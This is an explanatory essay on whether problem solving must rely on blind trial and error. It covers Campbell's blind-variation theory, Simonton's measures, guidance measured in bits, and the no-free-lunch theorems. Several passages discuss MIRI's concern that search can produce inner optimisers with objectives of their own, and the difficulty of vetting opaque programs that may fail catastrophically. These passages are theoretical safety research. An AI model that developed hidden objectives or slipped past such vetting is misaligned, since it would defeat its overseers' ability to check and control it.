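# Is Blind Generate-and-Test Unavoidable in General Problem Solving?

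## What is blind generate-and-test, and when would it be unavoidable?

Generate-and-test is a method of problem solving in which a searcher produces candidate solutions and keeps those that pass a test. Someone who has forgotten a door code and tries the possibilities one by one is using it, as is a chemist who tries one catalyst after another. Biologists describe natural selection in much the same way, with mutation as the source of candidates and survival as the test. The method is blind when the chance of producing a candidate does not depend on how good the candidate is, so only the test separates good candidates from bad ones.

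Blind search works when there are few candidates. The dispute is about general problem solvers, meaning people, animals or machines that face problems they do not yet know how to solve. Some philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers hold that such a solver must resort to blind trial at some point, while others hold that knowledge and reasoning can take its place. Part of the disagreement is verbal. Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian ‘blind’ hypothesis formation revisited*, reviewed four decades of argument over whether scientists form hypotheses blindly and concluded that the two sides accept much the same facts but differ over what to call them.

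### The parts of a search

Every search of this kind has a generator, which produces candidates, and a test, which accepts, rejects or scores them. The search space is the set of all candidates the generator could produce. People can often write a test long before they have an equally good generator. For example, a computer can instantly check that two primes multiply to a given 600-digit number, but finding those primes is much harder.

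*The Famine of Forte* (Montañez, 2016) gives a formal version broad enough to cover evolutionary algorithms and much of machine learning. A search problem has a finite search space, a target set of good candidates within it, and an external source of information, such as a scoring function or a body of data. At each step, the algorithm uses the history so far to assign a probability to every candidate, draws one according to those probabilities, looks up the information source's output for it, and adds the result to the history. The search succeeds if any candidate drawn is in the target set. The algorithm never has direct access to that set, so it can learn where good candidates are only through the information source, which may be accurate, noisy or misleading.

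In black-box search, the searcher learns about the problem only by submitting candidates and reading their scores. For example, a person does black-box search when they try combinations on a lock without unscrewing the back to see how it works.

Generate-and-test also assumes that the searcher can discard a failed trial. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) distinguishes selection processes, which can try any candidate at any time and where only the final pick matters, from control processes, such as a heat-seeking missile, which follow a single path and cannot undo it. A controller can still use generate-and-test by running the trials inside a model of the world, but then the quality of the model limits the quality of its choices.

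### Orderly but blind, random but guided

A search can be perfectly systematic and still blind. *Creativity and Discovery as Blind Variation* (2015), a set of lecture slides, uses the example of a radar beam that sweeps the whole horizon at a steady rate, giving every direction the same attention although only some hold anything worth finding. Trying 0000, 0001, 0002 and so on at a lock involves no randomness, but it is also blind because a code's place in the sequence has no connection with whether it opens the lock. A darts player's throws, by contrast, are random but guided, because they scatter around the spot the player is aiming at and hit the bullseye far more often than its share of the wall would suggest.

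A process can also be blind when some candidates are likelier than others. Some stretches of a genome mutate more often than others, and ultraviolet light raises the rate, yet biologists still call mutation undirected. The reason, Kronfeldner explains, is that the likelier mutations are not likelier *because* they would help the organism. She separates this sense of "blind" (undirected) from two others that people confuse with it: "random", meaning that all candidates are equally likely, and "unjustified", meaning that nobody knows in advance whether the candidate is worthwhile. "Unjustified" is by far the weakest of the three, since it covers even a specialist's well-informed guess if that guess might fail.

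Whether blindness comes in degrees depends on the definition. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, defines it by how little the creator knows beforehand about a candidate's usefulness, on a scale from zero to one, so an idea can be partly blind. On the biologists' definition, which Kronfeldner prefers, variation can be more or less directed, but it is undirected only when it has no direction at all. The choice of definition matters much less once we measure the guidance itself. A generator with no guidance is blind, one with a trace of it is nearly blind, and an expert with a strong hunch is neither, even if the hunch turns out wrong.

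### Measuring guidance

Suppose that trials are independent and each succeeds with probability p. The searcher makes one trial for certain and, with probability 1 − p, is then back at the start. The expected number of trials N therefore satisfies N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p. Now let p₀ be the chance of success per trial without guidance, usually the share of the search space that counts as a solution. Guidance, in bits, is

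log₂(p/p₀).

One bit of guidance doubles the chance of success per trial and halves the expected number of trials. Ten bits cut that number by a factor of about a thousand. Zero bits is blind search, and a negative value is worse than blind search, as when a false hint steers the searcher away from the answer. The difficulty of the whole problem, log₂(1/p₀), is the sum of log₂(p/p₀), which guidance covers, and log₂(1/p), which the searcher has to cover through trials.

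A lock with four wheels of ten digits each has 10,000 combinations, one of which opens it. Random guessing therefore needs 10,000 tries on average, and the difficulty is about 13.3 bits. (Trying each code once, in order, takes at most 10,000 tries and about half that on average.) If the lock clicks whenever a wheel reaches its correct digit, the searcher can settle the wheels one at a time, with at most ten tries per wheel and 40 in all. That is 250 times fewer tries, so the clicks provide just under 8 bits of guidance and the searcher covers the remaining 5.3 bits by trial. The gap widens quickly as wheels are added. With ten wheels, the searcher could need ten billion tries if the lock is silent, but at most 100 if it clicks.

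The searcher at the clicking lock still has no idea which digit to try next, so the search on each wheel is blind. But because the click shows when a wheel is right, the searcher can test each digit separately, which replaces one blind search through 10,000 codes with four blind searches through ten digits each. Much of the argument about blind search is in effect about how often real problems let a searcher test parts of a candidate separately.

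Guidance can also come from knowledge the searcher already has. A thief who believes that people choose birthdays might put nine guesses in ten on the 366 calendar dates and spread the rest evenly over the other 9,634 codes. Against a lock whose code is a date, each guess has a chance of about 1 in 407, which is 4.6 bits better than blind. Against any other lock, the thief does 3.3 bits worse than blind. If the factory sets all codes at random, these gains and losses cancel, the average chance per guess is 1 in 10,000, and the thief is searching blindly however uneven the guesses are. If one owner in ten uses a date and the others choose evenly among the remaining codes, the average rises to about 1 in 3,900, which is 1.35 bits better than blind. Guidance therefore depends on how well a generator fits the problems it meets, and a single quick success on one lock does not establish that fit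 because it could be luck.

Search theorists call this quantity active information. Montañez uses it to express how far an algorithm improves on uniform random sampling. *Assessing, testing and estimating the amount of fine-tuning* (Díaz-Pachón and Hössjer, 2022) develops statistical methods for estimating it from repeated runs of a search. *The Search for a Search* (Dembski and Marks, 2010) used it earlier. Dembski was writing from the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, but the calculation does not depend on that position.

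Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, describes a related measure based on results instead of trials. It takes the fraction of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved and converts it to bits. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, reaching the second-best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits. A one-in-a-million result scores 19.9. Readers of Yudkowsky's post objected that the measure ignores the number of trials. This matters here because a blind searcher who tries a million candidates may well find a one-in-a-million result, and so score about 20 bits of optimisation power without any guidance.

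Counting guidance per trial avoids that problem but leaves two others. It ignores how much computation each trial takes, so a generator that computes for a year and then produces the right answer on its first try gets the highest possible score. It also depends on the baseline. *How to measure optimisation power* raises the question of what "a million random tries" means, and there is often no single answer. In Simonton's example, James Watson used models to find out how the bases lined up inside DNA's double helix, knowing that one of four combinations had to work. He had almost no guidance in choosing among those four and simply tried them, but it took a great deal of guidance to get down to four from all the structures a chemist might have drawn. Both assessments are correct, so a claim about how blind a search was needs to specify which space of possibilities it refers to.

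### Three readings of "unavoidable"

The strict reading is that every step of problem solving is blind. This is false, because the clicking lock is a counterexample, and so is any cook who uses knowledge of food to choose what to add. Hardly anyone defends the strict reading. Even *Creativity and Discovery as Blind Variation*, which is sympathetic to blind variation, lists as a misconception the idea that the theory rejects expertise.

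A more serious claim, the residual reading, is that guidance can shrink a search but some blind step always remains where knowledge runs out. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski take this view in *Embedded Agency*, a series on the theory of agents from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They write that once a solver has split a problem up as far as it knows how, it "must rely on some trial and error". The clicking lock is an example. But the remaining search could take forty tries or forty quadrillion, and only the second would be a practical concern. The claim also becomes trivial if "blind" means only "might fail", because every solver short of omniscience then takes blind steps. The residual reading has content only if it means that guidance drops to around zero bits somewhere, and it matters in practice only if the space left to search at that point is large.

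On the historical reading, a solver can go straight to the answer today only because earlier blind search supplied the knowledge. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Principle of Blind Variation* grants that people tackling a practical problem have expectations about what will work, but traces those expectations to earlier trial and error whose successes were remembered. This is close to the psychologist Donald Campbell's position, quoted in *Without Miracles*, that blind variation underlies "all genuine increases in knowledge". A locksmith who opens a familiar lock at the first attempt does not contradict this claim, which is about where the skill came from. The claim therefore implies little about how much search a solver needs now, and could be true of one that never again needs more than a handful of trials.

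### The search that builds a system and the search it runs

In machine learning, programmers fix a program's general form and leave its many numerical settings (billions, in large systems) to a training procedure, which adjusts them until the program scores well on examples. The most common procedure, gradient descent, calculates which small change to each setting would reduce the error fastest, makes those changes, and repeats. In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The system learns a policy, which is a rule that gives each possible next step a probability. A language model is a program trained to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment of a word, and it writes by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities.

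Training is a search through possible programs, and the program it produces may or may not search when it runs. Demski's example of one that does is a chess program, which evaluates a large number of moves before playing one. A thermostat only corrects the temperature when it drifts, and a bottle cap does nothing, although both came from somebody's search for a good design. Beren's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* draws a similar line between systems that look for the best answer on the spot and systems that evaluate a function they have already learned, with people and other sophisticated systems somewhere in between. Looking for answers on the spot takes more computation at run time than evaluating a learned function, for which most of the computation was done in training.

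When a search produces something that is itself a searcher with an objective, the product is called an inner optimiser, or a mesa-optimiser in MIRI's vocabulary, and the process that found it is the base optimiser. The standard example is evolution producing human beings. Either level can be blind when the other is not. Undirected mutation led to brains that plan, and a careful engineer can design, with almost no blind steps, a password cracker that only enumerates possible passwords.

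### Blind and poorly controlled

A search is poorly controlled when the searcher cannot foresee or fully vet what it will produce. This is different from being blind, and a search can have either property without the other. Trying every code on a four-digit lock is completely blind but well controlled, because every candidate is a harmless number and the lock tests it perfectly. Gradient descent is not blind in this way, since it calculates a direction at each step, yet it produces programs whose workings their makers often cannot understand. People often confuse the two properties, and *The Principle of Blind Variation* comes close to doing so when it counts a deterministic system as blind if nobody can predict where it will settle without tracing its every step.

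MIRI uses a toy case to show how hard vetting can be. Suppose the searcher wants a program that prints only 1s, a single 0 would be a catastrophe, and nobody can understand the code, so the only option is to run the program and watch. Some programs print 1s for a very long time before printing a 0. To be sure that an arbitrary program of length L is safe, the searcher has to watch for at least as long as the slowest of these programs of that length takes to print its first 0. This waiting time grows with L faster than any computable function. Averaging over all programs of length L does not help, because their number grows only exponentially, and dividing by it still leaves growth faster than any computable function. The searcher would face the same problem however the program was found, even if a well-guided search had returned the same opaque code.

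The result concerns the worst case and applies when certainty is required. MIRI acknowledges that a short program deserves more trust than a long one because it has less room for a hard-coded exception, and says the problem would be easy if people could examine the code.

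## Why think new knowledge must begin in trial and error?

Most versions of the claim that some blind search must always remain go back to the American psychologist Donald Campbell, who published "Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes" in 1960. His theory, abbreviated BVSR, amounts to generate-and-test with a blind generator.

*Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (Simonton, 2013) traces the idea that new knowledge must begin in trial and error to the Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain. In 1855, four years before *On the Origin of Species*, Bain wrote that the only hope for inventors was to "multiply the chances by multiplying the experiments".

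### Campbell's argument

Campbell's case can be set out in four premises and a conclusion.

1. A real gain in knowledge goes beyond what the solver already knew.
2. A solver cannot use knowledge it does not yet have, so when it goes beyond what it knows it can only produce candidates and let a test pick among them.
3. Anything that shortens the search, such as a habit, a rule of thumb or a sense organ, is itself stored knowledge, and earlier blind variation and selective retention produced it.
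4. A solver that uses such a shortcut still varies something blindly at some level, for instance in thought instead of in action.
5. Therefore blind variation and selective retention underlie every real gain in knowledge.

Campbell called the process "fundamental to all inductive achievements" (quoted in *Universal Selection Theory*, a chapter of *Without Miracles*). He reasoned that real gains must have come from explorations "going beyond the limits of foresight or prescience, and in this sense blind" (quoted in Kronfeldner).

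The premises about shortcuts address the objection that people and animals rarely flail about. Someone in a dark room finds the door by bumping into walls, but with the light on they see it at once, and if they know the room they can plan a route in their head. Campbell arranged such abilities in a hierarchy, from trial and error by moving about, through an internalised trial and error in the senses, up to "thought trials" in the mind. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls an animal that can run thought trials a Popperian creature, after Karl Popper, because it can reject bad hypotheses in thought instead of dying from acting on them. Campbell held that all these abilities still depend on trial and error, since each came from earlier trials and involves running through alternatives internally.

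Campbell never defined "blind" exactly. In 1960 he gave two connotations, which Simonton quotes. One is that the variations do not depend on the conditions in which they occur. The other is that a correct trial is no more likely than any particular incorrect one, and no more likely late in the series than early. That amounts to no guidance and no learning from one trial to the next. By 1974 Campbell preferred the much weaker term "unjustified", which covers any guess that might fail, so showing that guesses are unjustified does not show that they are blind in the 1960 sense.

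Campbell's remarks on the Logic Theorist come close to the residual reading. This 1950s program proved theorems in symbolic logic, using partial knowledge to cut down the space it had to search. Beyond that, Campbell wrote, "the new discoveries must be produced by a blind generation of alternatives". In *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?*, an online discussion of this passage, one participant takes "blind" to also cover the program's rules of thumb, because they can fail. Another replies that Campbell did not consider the narrowing of the search blind. The reply fits Campbell's sentence better, since he placed the blind generation after the use of partial knowledge.

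### Meno's puzzle

In Plato's *Meno*, inquiry seems impossible. If we know something, we do not need to look for it, and if we do not know it, we cannot tell what to look for. Simonton, following the philosopher Thomas Nickles, connects this puzzle with BVSR. A searcher needs only criteria for judging candidates and does not have to know how to produce the new knowledge. Someone who has forgotten an acquaintance's name, for example, can still reject wrong names and recognise the right one.

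This reply shows that a solver can manage with a blind generator, not that the generator has to be blind. The forgetful person may remember that the name was Italian and began with M. Solvers can likewise use facts that bear on the solution before they have it. Meno's dilemma treats knowledge as all or nothing, and so does Campbell's second premise if it is meant to establish zero guidance.

### Splitting a problem as far as it will go

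*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It considers agents that are part of the world they act on, and so are smaller than that world and made of parts. Such an agent cannot think in a single indivisible step, so it has to break a problem into smaller computations. It can design some of these itself, but in a hard problem it has to find the rest by trial and error. MIRI's web version gives the example of machine translation, where programmers find it easier to write a program that searches for a good translation system than to write the system directly.

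The two researchers do not welcome this conclusion, because a large search may find inner optimisers with their own objectives. They suggest that perhaps we should solve problems by figuring things out instead of searching, but then ask how anyone could solve a problem they do not yet know how to solve "other than by trying things". They leave the question open.

The difficulty of answering this question does not prove that new knowledge must begin in trial and error. Demski and Garrabrant write that, in theory, the only ways we understand how to optimise resemble collecting things we don't understand and checking whether they achieve the goal. Their claim describes what researchers knew how to do in 2019. It also concerns candidates that the tester doesn't understand, which is a problem of control and doesn't show that the candidates were generated blindly.

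A solver that can no longer split a problem may still have guidance about which candidates to try. Suppose it is left with 1,000 candidates, one of them correct. It may know from similar problems that the answer lies among a certain 20 of them nine times in ten. A guess from those 20 then succeeds with probability 0.045 instead of 0.001, which is about 5.5 bits better than blind. To get from "some trying remains" to "some blind trying remains", the argument needs the further premise that the solver has no such knowledge left. That is sometimes true, but being unable to split the problem further doesn't guarantee it.

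### Is the claim true by definition?

*Universal Selection Theory* accepts that Campbell's argument may look like a tautology, such as "a bachelor is an unmarried male", when it is worded to make blind trial necessary. The chapter adds that a tautology is not false, and that Campbell also made a bolder claim about all inductive achievements that could in principle be refuted.

Kronfeldner traces the necessity of trial and error to how creativity and foresight are defined. If creativity means going beyond what one knows, and foresight means already knowing, then no creative step can rest on foresight, and a God-like creator who foresaw everything could not be creative. She accepts this inference but thinks it excludes very little. It rules out a solver that knows the answer beforehand. A matching definition, on which copying is not creative, rules out a solver that passively takes the answer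 from its surroundings. Human scientists do neither, but that doesn't explain how they think.

Measuring guidance in bits shows how little the definitions exclude. If one candidate in a million solves a problem, the difficulty is about 20 bits. The definitions exclude a solver who is certain to succeed on the first attempt, and so has all 20 bits of guidance. A solver whose first guess has an even chance of being right has about 19 bits, but still does not know in advance whether the guess will work. This solver's idea is unjustified and therefore blind under Campbell's 1974 wording, but far from blind under his 1960 wording.

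### Analogy, inference and expertise

Kronfeldner's main example is the chemist August Kekulé, who proposed in the nineteenth century that the benzene molecule is a ring. Kekulé's knowledge of chemistry, including the properties of benzene, made some structures more likely to occur to him than others. He then used the same knowledge to judge the ring hypothesis. Kronfeldner calls this coupling because the factors that determine which ideas survive also influence which ideas appear, which doesn't happen with undirected mutation.

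Coupling in Kekulé's case was only partial. His existing knowledge did not determine the ring structure, and a solver may have to revise some earlier beliefs to reach a workable hypothesis. Coincidental factors from outside the knowledge that defined the problem also played a part. Defenders of Campbell regard these factors as the blind component, while critics think Kekulé's knowledge prepared him to use a chance cue.

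The critics also have more systematic evidence. The psychologist Robert Sternberg reviewed studies comparing experts with novices and found that experts usually did better, even on problems that called for some creativity. Howard Gardner found in his biographical studies that eminent creators typically spent about ten years absorbing their field before making their first important contribution. These findings count directly against zero guidance, because the experts did not know the answers in advance but were still more likely than novices to reach them.

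Simonton answers that analogy and similar techniques are "weak methods", which cannot guarantee success. A person may try several analogies, give up, work backwards from the goal for a while, and finally get the idea when their mind wanders. The choice between methods then becomes a second layer of trial and error, on top of the choice between ideas. However, a method that often fails can still provide a lot of guidance. An analogy that works one time in five, on a problem where one candidate in a million works, supplies more than 17 bits. Guidance is more plausibly absent in the second layer, since people often have no idea which method will help, but there are far fewer options to choose from. Simonton lists nineteen kinds of creative process, and if exactly one of them suited a problem, choosing among them blindly would leave only about 4 bits to trial and error.

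### Where the guidance came from

A defender of Campbell can accept the point about Kekulé and still ask how he acquired his knowledge of chemistry. Principia Cybernetica Web takes this approach when it describes present expectations as remembered successes and failures. The philosophers Edward Stein and Peter Lipton developed the argument further by pointing out that evolution does not explore every possibility either. A lineage that has evolved a half-wing may go on to evolve a full wing, but it is very unlikely to grow an arm in the same place. Past selection therefore narrows future variation, and Stein and Lipton held that knowledge narrows a scientist's hypotheses in the same way.

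Kronfeldner replies that they treat two different effects as one. Past selection among giraffes limits the forms that a new giraffe can take. The height of the trees determines which giraffes do well, but it does not make mutations for long necks more likely. In science, one body of knowledge has both effects, because it is the product of earlier selection and also the standard by which the scientist will judge the next idea. A chemist has this knowledge because of earlier trials, but it still steers the chemist towards ideas that are likely to pass.

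The regress is therefore a reasonable argument for the historical reading, particularly if it runs back to undirected mutation, but it does not show that present thinking is blind. Campbell's hierarchy required only that at least one level be blind, and that level could lie millions of years in the past.

His remaining premise is that using a shortcut involves fresh blind variation at some level. The other premises in the argument about present thinking follow from definitions, but this one needs evidence about how shortcuts work, and it looks false for some of them.

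### Results without trials

Simonton's own example of a problem that needs no trials is the quadratic equation. To solve x² + 4x + 5 = 0, a student puts the three coefficients into the formula and gets x = −2 ± i, where i is the square root of −1. The student doesn't generate or reject any alternatives. The answer may be new to the student, and it is certain to be right if the student makes no arithmetic mistakes.

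Simonton classes this as routine expertise, not creativity. Campbell could add that he was speaking of *inductive* achievements, conclusions that go beyond the available evidence, whereas the formula only gives what the equation already implies. Both replies are fair, but they narrow the thesis. Someone who multiplies two large numbers that nobody has multiplied before learns something nobody knew, without any search. If such a calculation is not a "genuine" increase in knowledge, the thesis leaves out a large part of what a problem solver does.

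Other procedures use trial and error but are not blind. One finds the square root of 2 by dividing 2 by a guess and averaging the result with that guess to get the next one. Starting from 1, this gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.414216, which is correct to five decimal places. The earlier guesses are wrong, but each error determines the next guess. Simonton accepts that such iterations are not blind variations, because they become more sighted as they go.

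Deduction replaces trial when the solver has a procedure that is sure to reach the answer, but this does not refute Campbell's argument. Someone had to find the procedure, and finding a proof is often much harder than checking one. The Logic Theorist worked entirely in deductive logic and still had to search, because the rules of logic determine which steps are allowed but not which ones lead to the theorem.

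### Simonton's measure

The slides *Creativity as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (2021) separate BVSR as a philosophical proposition from BVSR as a psychological hypothesis and argue that the two support each other. As a hypothesis about human thought, it needs quantities that someone could measure. Simonton gives each idea three numbers between 0 and 1, all from the thinker's own point of view:

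- p, the initial probability that the person will produce the idea;
- u, the usefulness the idea turns out to have;
- v, how far the person knew that usefulness beforehand.

(This p belongs to a single idea, while the p in the guidance formula was the chance that a trial succeeds.) An idea is creative if it is original, useful and surprising, and sighted if it is probable, useful and known to be useful:

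c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

s = p × u × v

Suppose an engineer has a one-in-ten chance of thinking of a design, the design meets nine tenths of the requirements, and the strength of the engineer's hunch about it, v, is 0.5. Then c = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.405, and s = 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.045. In 2013 Simonton defined blindness as 1 − s, which makes the idea 95.5 per cent blind. In 2022 he defined it by v alone, which makes the same idea 50 per cent blind.

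Under these definitions highly creative ideas cannot be highly sighted, and the limit is easy to derive. For a fully useful idea, u = 1, so s = pv and

c = (1 − p)(1 − v) = 1 − (p + v) + s.

For a given s, creativity is greatest when p + v is smallest, which happens when p and v both equal √s. Therefore c cannot exceed (1 − √s)². For example, an idea with a sightedness of 0.25 has a creativity of at most 0.25, which it reaches when p and v are both 0.5. The limit is even lower for a less useful idea.

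Simonton anticipated the objection that this is a tautology. He replied that the formulas make an interesting prediction, a roughly triangular scatter of ideas in which creativity is uniformly low at the sighted end and ranges from low to high at the blind end. His simulation of 10,000 hypothetical ideas produced such a scatter. But the limit above holds whatever numbers the simulation uses, so the plot illustrates the definitions and provides no evidence about people.

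He also showed that leaving v out does not help the critics, because originality, 1 − p, still falls as p rises. He argued that they could avoid this result only by saying that the most original ideas are the most probable. This argument is persuasive if "original" means improbable for the person who has the idea, but less so if it means new to the world. A mathematician who at once thinks of an unprecedented proof and sees that it works scores zero for creativity on this measure. Yet a critic of Campbell would want to cite exactly this kind of case, in which someone has that much guidance on a new problem.

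Simonton has a good reason for including v, since it keeps luck from counting as insight. He imagines someone who habitually calls heads and happens to bet on a coin secretly loaded towards heads. Without v, the habit would count as sighted. Averaging over many problems also solves this, without asking what the person knows. If as many coins favour tails as heads, the habit is worth zero bits.

### Picasso's sketches

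The best-known test of the theory used the 45 numbered and dated sketches that Picasso left for *Guernica*, his mural of 1937. In a 2007 study, Simonton separated them into 79 individual figures and asked people to arrange these in the order that best showed progress towards the finished work. The participants agreed closely, with a composite score of 0.85. By their judgement, Picasso had not moved steadily towards the final version, but had tried and dropped ideas such as a mother carrying her dead child up a ladder. Simonton took this backtracking as a sign of blindness, because a person who cannot tell in advance which ideas are good should produce good and bad ones in no particular order.

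In *An Analysis of the ‘Blind Variation and Selective Retention’ Theory of Creativity*, Gabora (2011) disputes both the measurement and the inference. When Picasso finished with the mother and turned to another part of the canvas, the change could look like backtracking even though he had abandoned nothing. The participants were judging similarity, but drawings can be similar in many respects, and Picasso might have weighed those respects differently than the participants did. He may also have been thinking continuously about the whole painting while sketching only parts of it. On this view, the sketch with the ladder was a step forward because drawing it taught him something about the scene that shaped his next idea.

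Gabora's theoretical objections concern natural selection. Selection explains a change only if the variation is close to random, because otherwise the bias in the variation explains it. Selection also requires candidates to face the same test, whereas each of Picasso's sketches altered the standard for the next. Darwin's theory also does not predict backtracking, since organisms have many mechanisms that prevent abrupt change. In her view, creative people produce a few possibilities intelligently rather than many blindly, because human memory stores related items so that one can bring another to mind even if the person has never noticed the connection.

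Simonton first replied that a later sketch need not replace an earlier one, and that Picasso was adding to a stock of alternatives from which he could choose at the end. By 2022 Simonton had dropped the comparison with Darwin altogether and called his earlier use of the word "Darwinian" a mistake that Campbell had taken care to avoid. Dropping the comparison answers the objections about inheritance and natural selection but leaves the problems of measurement unsolved. Simonton now says that single cases can illustrate the theory but not confirm it.

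Even with perfect measurements, backtracking would be evidence only that Picasso was not improving steadily from one sketch to the next. It would not be evidence that his sketches were no better than blind ones, because independent trials show no upward trend whatever their chance of success. A good darts player guides every throw, yet the hundredth is no better on average than the first. The small number of sketches suggests that Picasso's were better than blind. If each of the 79 figures had been a separate trial and only one had been usable, trial would account for about 6.3 bits of the search, a tiny part of the information needed to single out one of the possible ways to fill a sheet of paper.

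### Trials below the surface

Picasso's visible sketches might be the survivors of a much larger search in his head. The mathematician Henri Poincaré proposed something similar, that ideas combine blindly outside awareness until a promising combination becomes conscious, though he admitted that he had no evidence for it. Kronfeldner calls this the hidden chaos argument and answers it with a series of experiments by Colleen Seifert and colleagues. If people searched unconsciously during a break from a problem, longer breaks should have produced more insights, but they did not. Insight became considerably more likely only when people had reached an impasse before the break and then came across a relevant cue during it. These results do not rule out unconscious trials, but they suggest that insight depends heavily on a prepared mind and an outside hint.

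Norman Maier's two-string problem, from the 1930s, fits the same pattern. People must tie together two cords that hang from a ceiling too far apart for anyone to hold both. The inventive solution is to fasten a pair of pliers to one cord and set it swinging. Simonton cites this as a creative idea because it was improbable and surprising, and even people with experience of pendulums were no more likely to think of it. But most of those who found it needed a hint from the experimenter. A hint that makes the solution more likely guides the search, even if the solution surprises the person who finds it.

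### What Simonton still claims

Sternberg once called BVSR a "conventional religious faith", and Simonton has since withdrawn much of what the critics attacked. He no longer equates blind with random. He no longer uses the equal-odds rule to test the theory. Under that rule, a creator's ratio of successes to attempts stays the same however much they produce. He denies that the theory ever dismissed expertise or intention, arguing that someone who expects many failures needs unusual persistence. He argues against Kronfeldner that blindness can come in degrees, as it does in eyesight, and he thinks that much everyday creativity is partly blind and partly guided. He expects expertise to matter more in physics than in poetry.

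He still holds that nobody can avoid mistakes once they reach the limits of what they know. Most of his critics would agree, because this is blindness only in the weak sense, which applies even to the solver with 19 bits of guidance out of 20.

Simonton says the theory would be refuted as an account of exceptional creativity if a large, representative sample of well-documented creative episodes showed that highly creative people usually get their best ideas on the first try. The anecdotes he collects suggest that they don't. The physicist Michael Faraday wrote that even in the most successful cases, less than a tenth of an investigator's suggestions and preliminary conclusions came to anything. A success rate of one in ten leaves about 3.3 bits of information to be found by trial. Whether the ideas were blind depends on how many of them would have succeeded if Faraday had known no physics.

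## Do the no-free-lunch theorems rule out better-than-blind search?

Computer scientists have proved something that looks very much like a claim philosophers and psychologists have not established, that a problem solver's guidance must fall to zero. Under the no-free-lunch theorems, all search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, so none does better on that average than trying candidates in random order. Many people conclude that no general problem solver can beat blind search.

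A thief who tries birthdays as combinations gains nothing on average if the locks are set at random. The no-free-lunch theorems extend this result to every search method and every problem.

### Wolpert and Macready's theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, start with a finite set X of candidates and a finite set Y of possible scores. A problem is a function f that gives each candidate a score. Writing |X| for the number of candidates and |Y| for the number of scores, there are |Y| to the power |X| possible problems, so ten candidates and two scores give 1,024. A search algorithm is a rule that takes the candidates tried so far, with their scores, and picks a new one. Let d be a sequence of scores that an algorithm might see in its first m trials. Then for any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

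Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂),

where the sum runs over all possible problems. In other words, any given sequence of scores turns up equally often for both algorithms. It follows that they have the same average on any measure of success that depends only on the scores, such as the best score so far or the number of trials needed to reach the top score. An algorithm that always moves towards higher scores finds the highest one no faster, on average, than an algorithm that always moves towards lower ones.

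Culberson's *On the Futility of Blind Search* gives a short proof. It imagines an opponent inside the black box who makes up the problem during the search, rolling a die to score each new candidate the searcher submits. Every complete table of scores is equally likely to result, so this amounts to drawing a problem at random from the set of all problems. The die rolls don't depend on which candidate the searcher submits, so no way of choosing candidates can improve the scores.

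The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The search is black-box, and only complete candidates receive scores. Wolpert and Macready exclude branch and bound, a method that scores partial solutions and can discard a whole group of candidates at once.
- The searcher never tries the same candidate twice, or at least repeats don't count. A forgetful searcher with three candidates, one of them good, needs three tries on average, while one that remembers its failures needs two.
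- The only cost is the number of trials, however much computation each one takes.
- Every possible problem counts equally in the average.

### Three candidates, one of them good

Suppose exactly one of three candidates, A, B and C, is good, and each is equally likely to be the good one. Any search order then finds it on the first, second or third trial with equal probability, so the search takes two trials on average. Using earlier results to choose the next candidate doesn't help, because a failure at A leaves B and C equally likely.

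Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, give the general formula. If n of the |X| candidates are good and could be anywhere, every method needs (|X| + 1)/(n + 1) trials on average to find one. That is 2 trials in this example and 5,000.5 for the silent four-digit lock.

The averages change once the searcher knows something about where the good candidate is likely to be.

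| Search order | All equally likely | C ruled out | A twice as likely as B or C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 2 | 2.25 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 2.5 | 2.25 |

In the last column, a searcher who starts with A succeeds on the first trial half the time instead of a third of the time, an improvement of about 0.6 bits of guidance.

### When one method can beat another

The original theorem averages over all possible problems, but this example uses only three of them. In 2001 Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved that every method has the same average over a set of equally likely problems exactly when the set is closed under permutation. This means that if we take any problem in the set and shuffle its scores among the candidates, the result is also in the set.

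Silent locks satisfy this condition. Exactly one code opens each lock, so shuffling the scores only moves the solution to another code, which gives another possible silent lock. Clicking locks don't satisfy it, because shuffling their scores can produce a pattern that no clicking lock has. If a code's score is the number of digits it gets right, every code that differs from the solution in one digit scores three out of four. Shuffling could give that score to codes that share no digits with the solution. Solving the wheels one at a time therefore beats random order on clicking locks without contradicting the theorem.

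Igel and Toussaint extended the condition to problems that are not equally likely. A problem's histogram is the number of candidates with each score. All methods have the same average on every measure of success if and only if any two problems with the same histogram are equally likely. Problems with different histograms can have different probabilities, because a searcher who knows how many solutions there are still doesn't know where they are. If two of the three candidates are good instead of one, the average number of trials falls from 2 to 4/3 for every search order.

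Few sets of problems are closed under permutation. With three candidates and two scores, 15 of the 255 possible sets are. With ten candidates and two scores, Igel and Toussaint's formula gives about one set in 10³⁰⁵. This count alone proves little, because the sets of problems we face are not drawn at random. Igel and Toussaint also argue, more convincingly, that in most real problems some candidates are neighbours, such as oven temperatures one degree apart, and neighbours tend to have related scores. Even the weak rule that the best candidate is never next to the worst prevents a set from being closed under permutation.

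Sroka (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, tested the no-free-lunch theorem on a very small scale. Sroka ran all 24 orders for visiting four points on all 16 functions that score each point 0 or 1, and the results agreed with the theorem. But when Sroka built new sets of problems by adding and subtracting those functions, some orders consistently did better than others.

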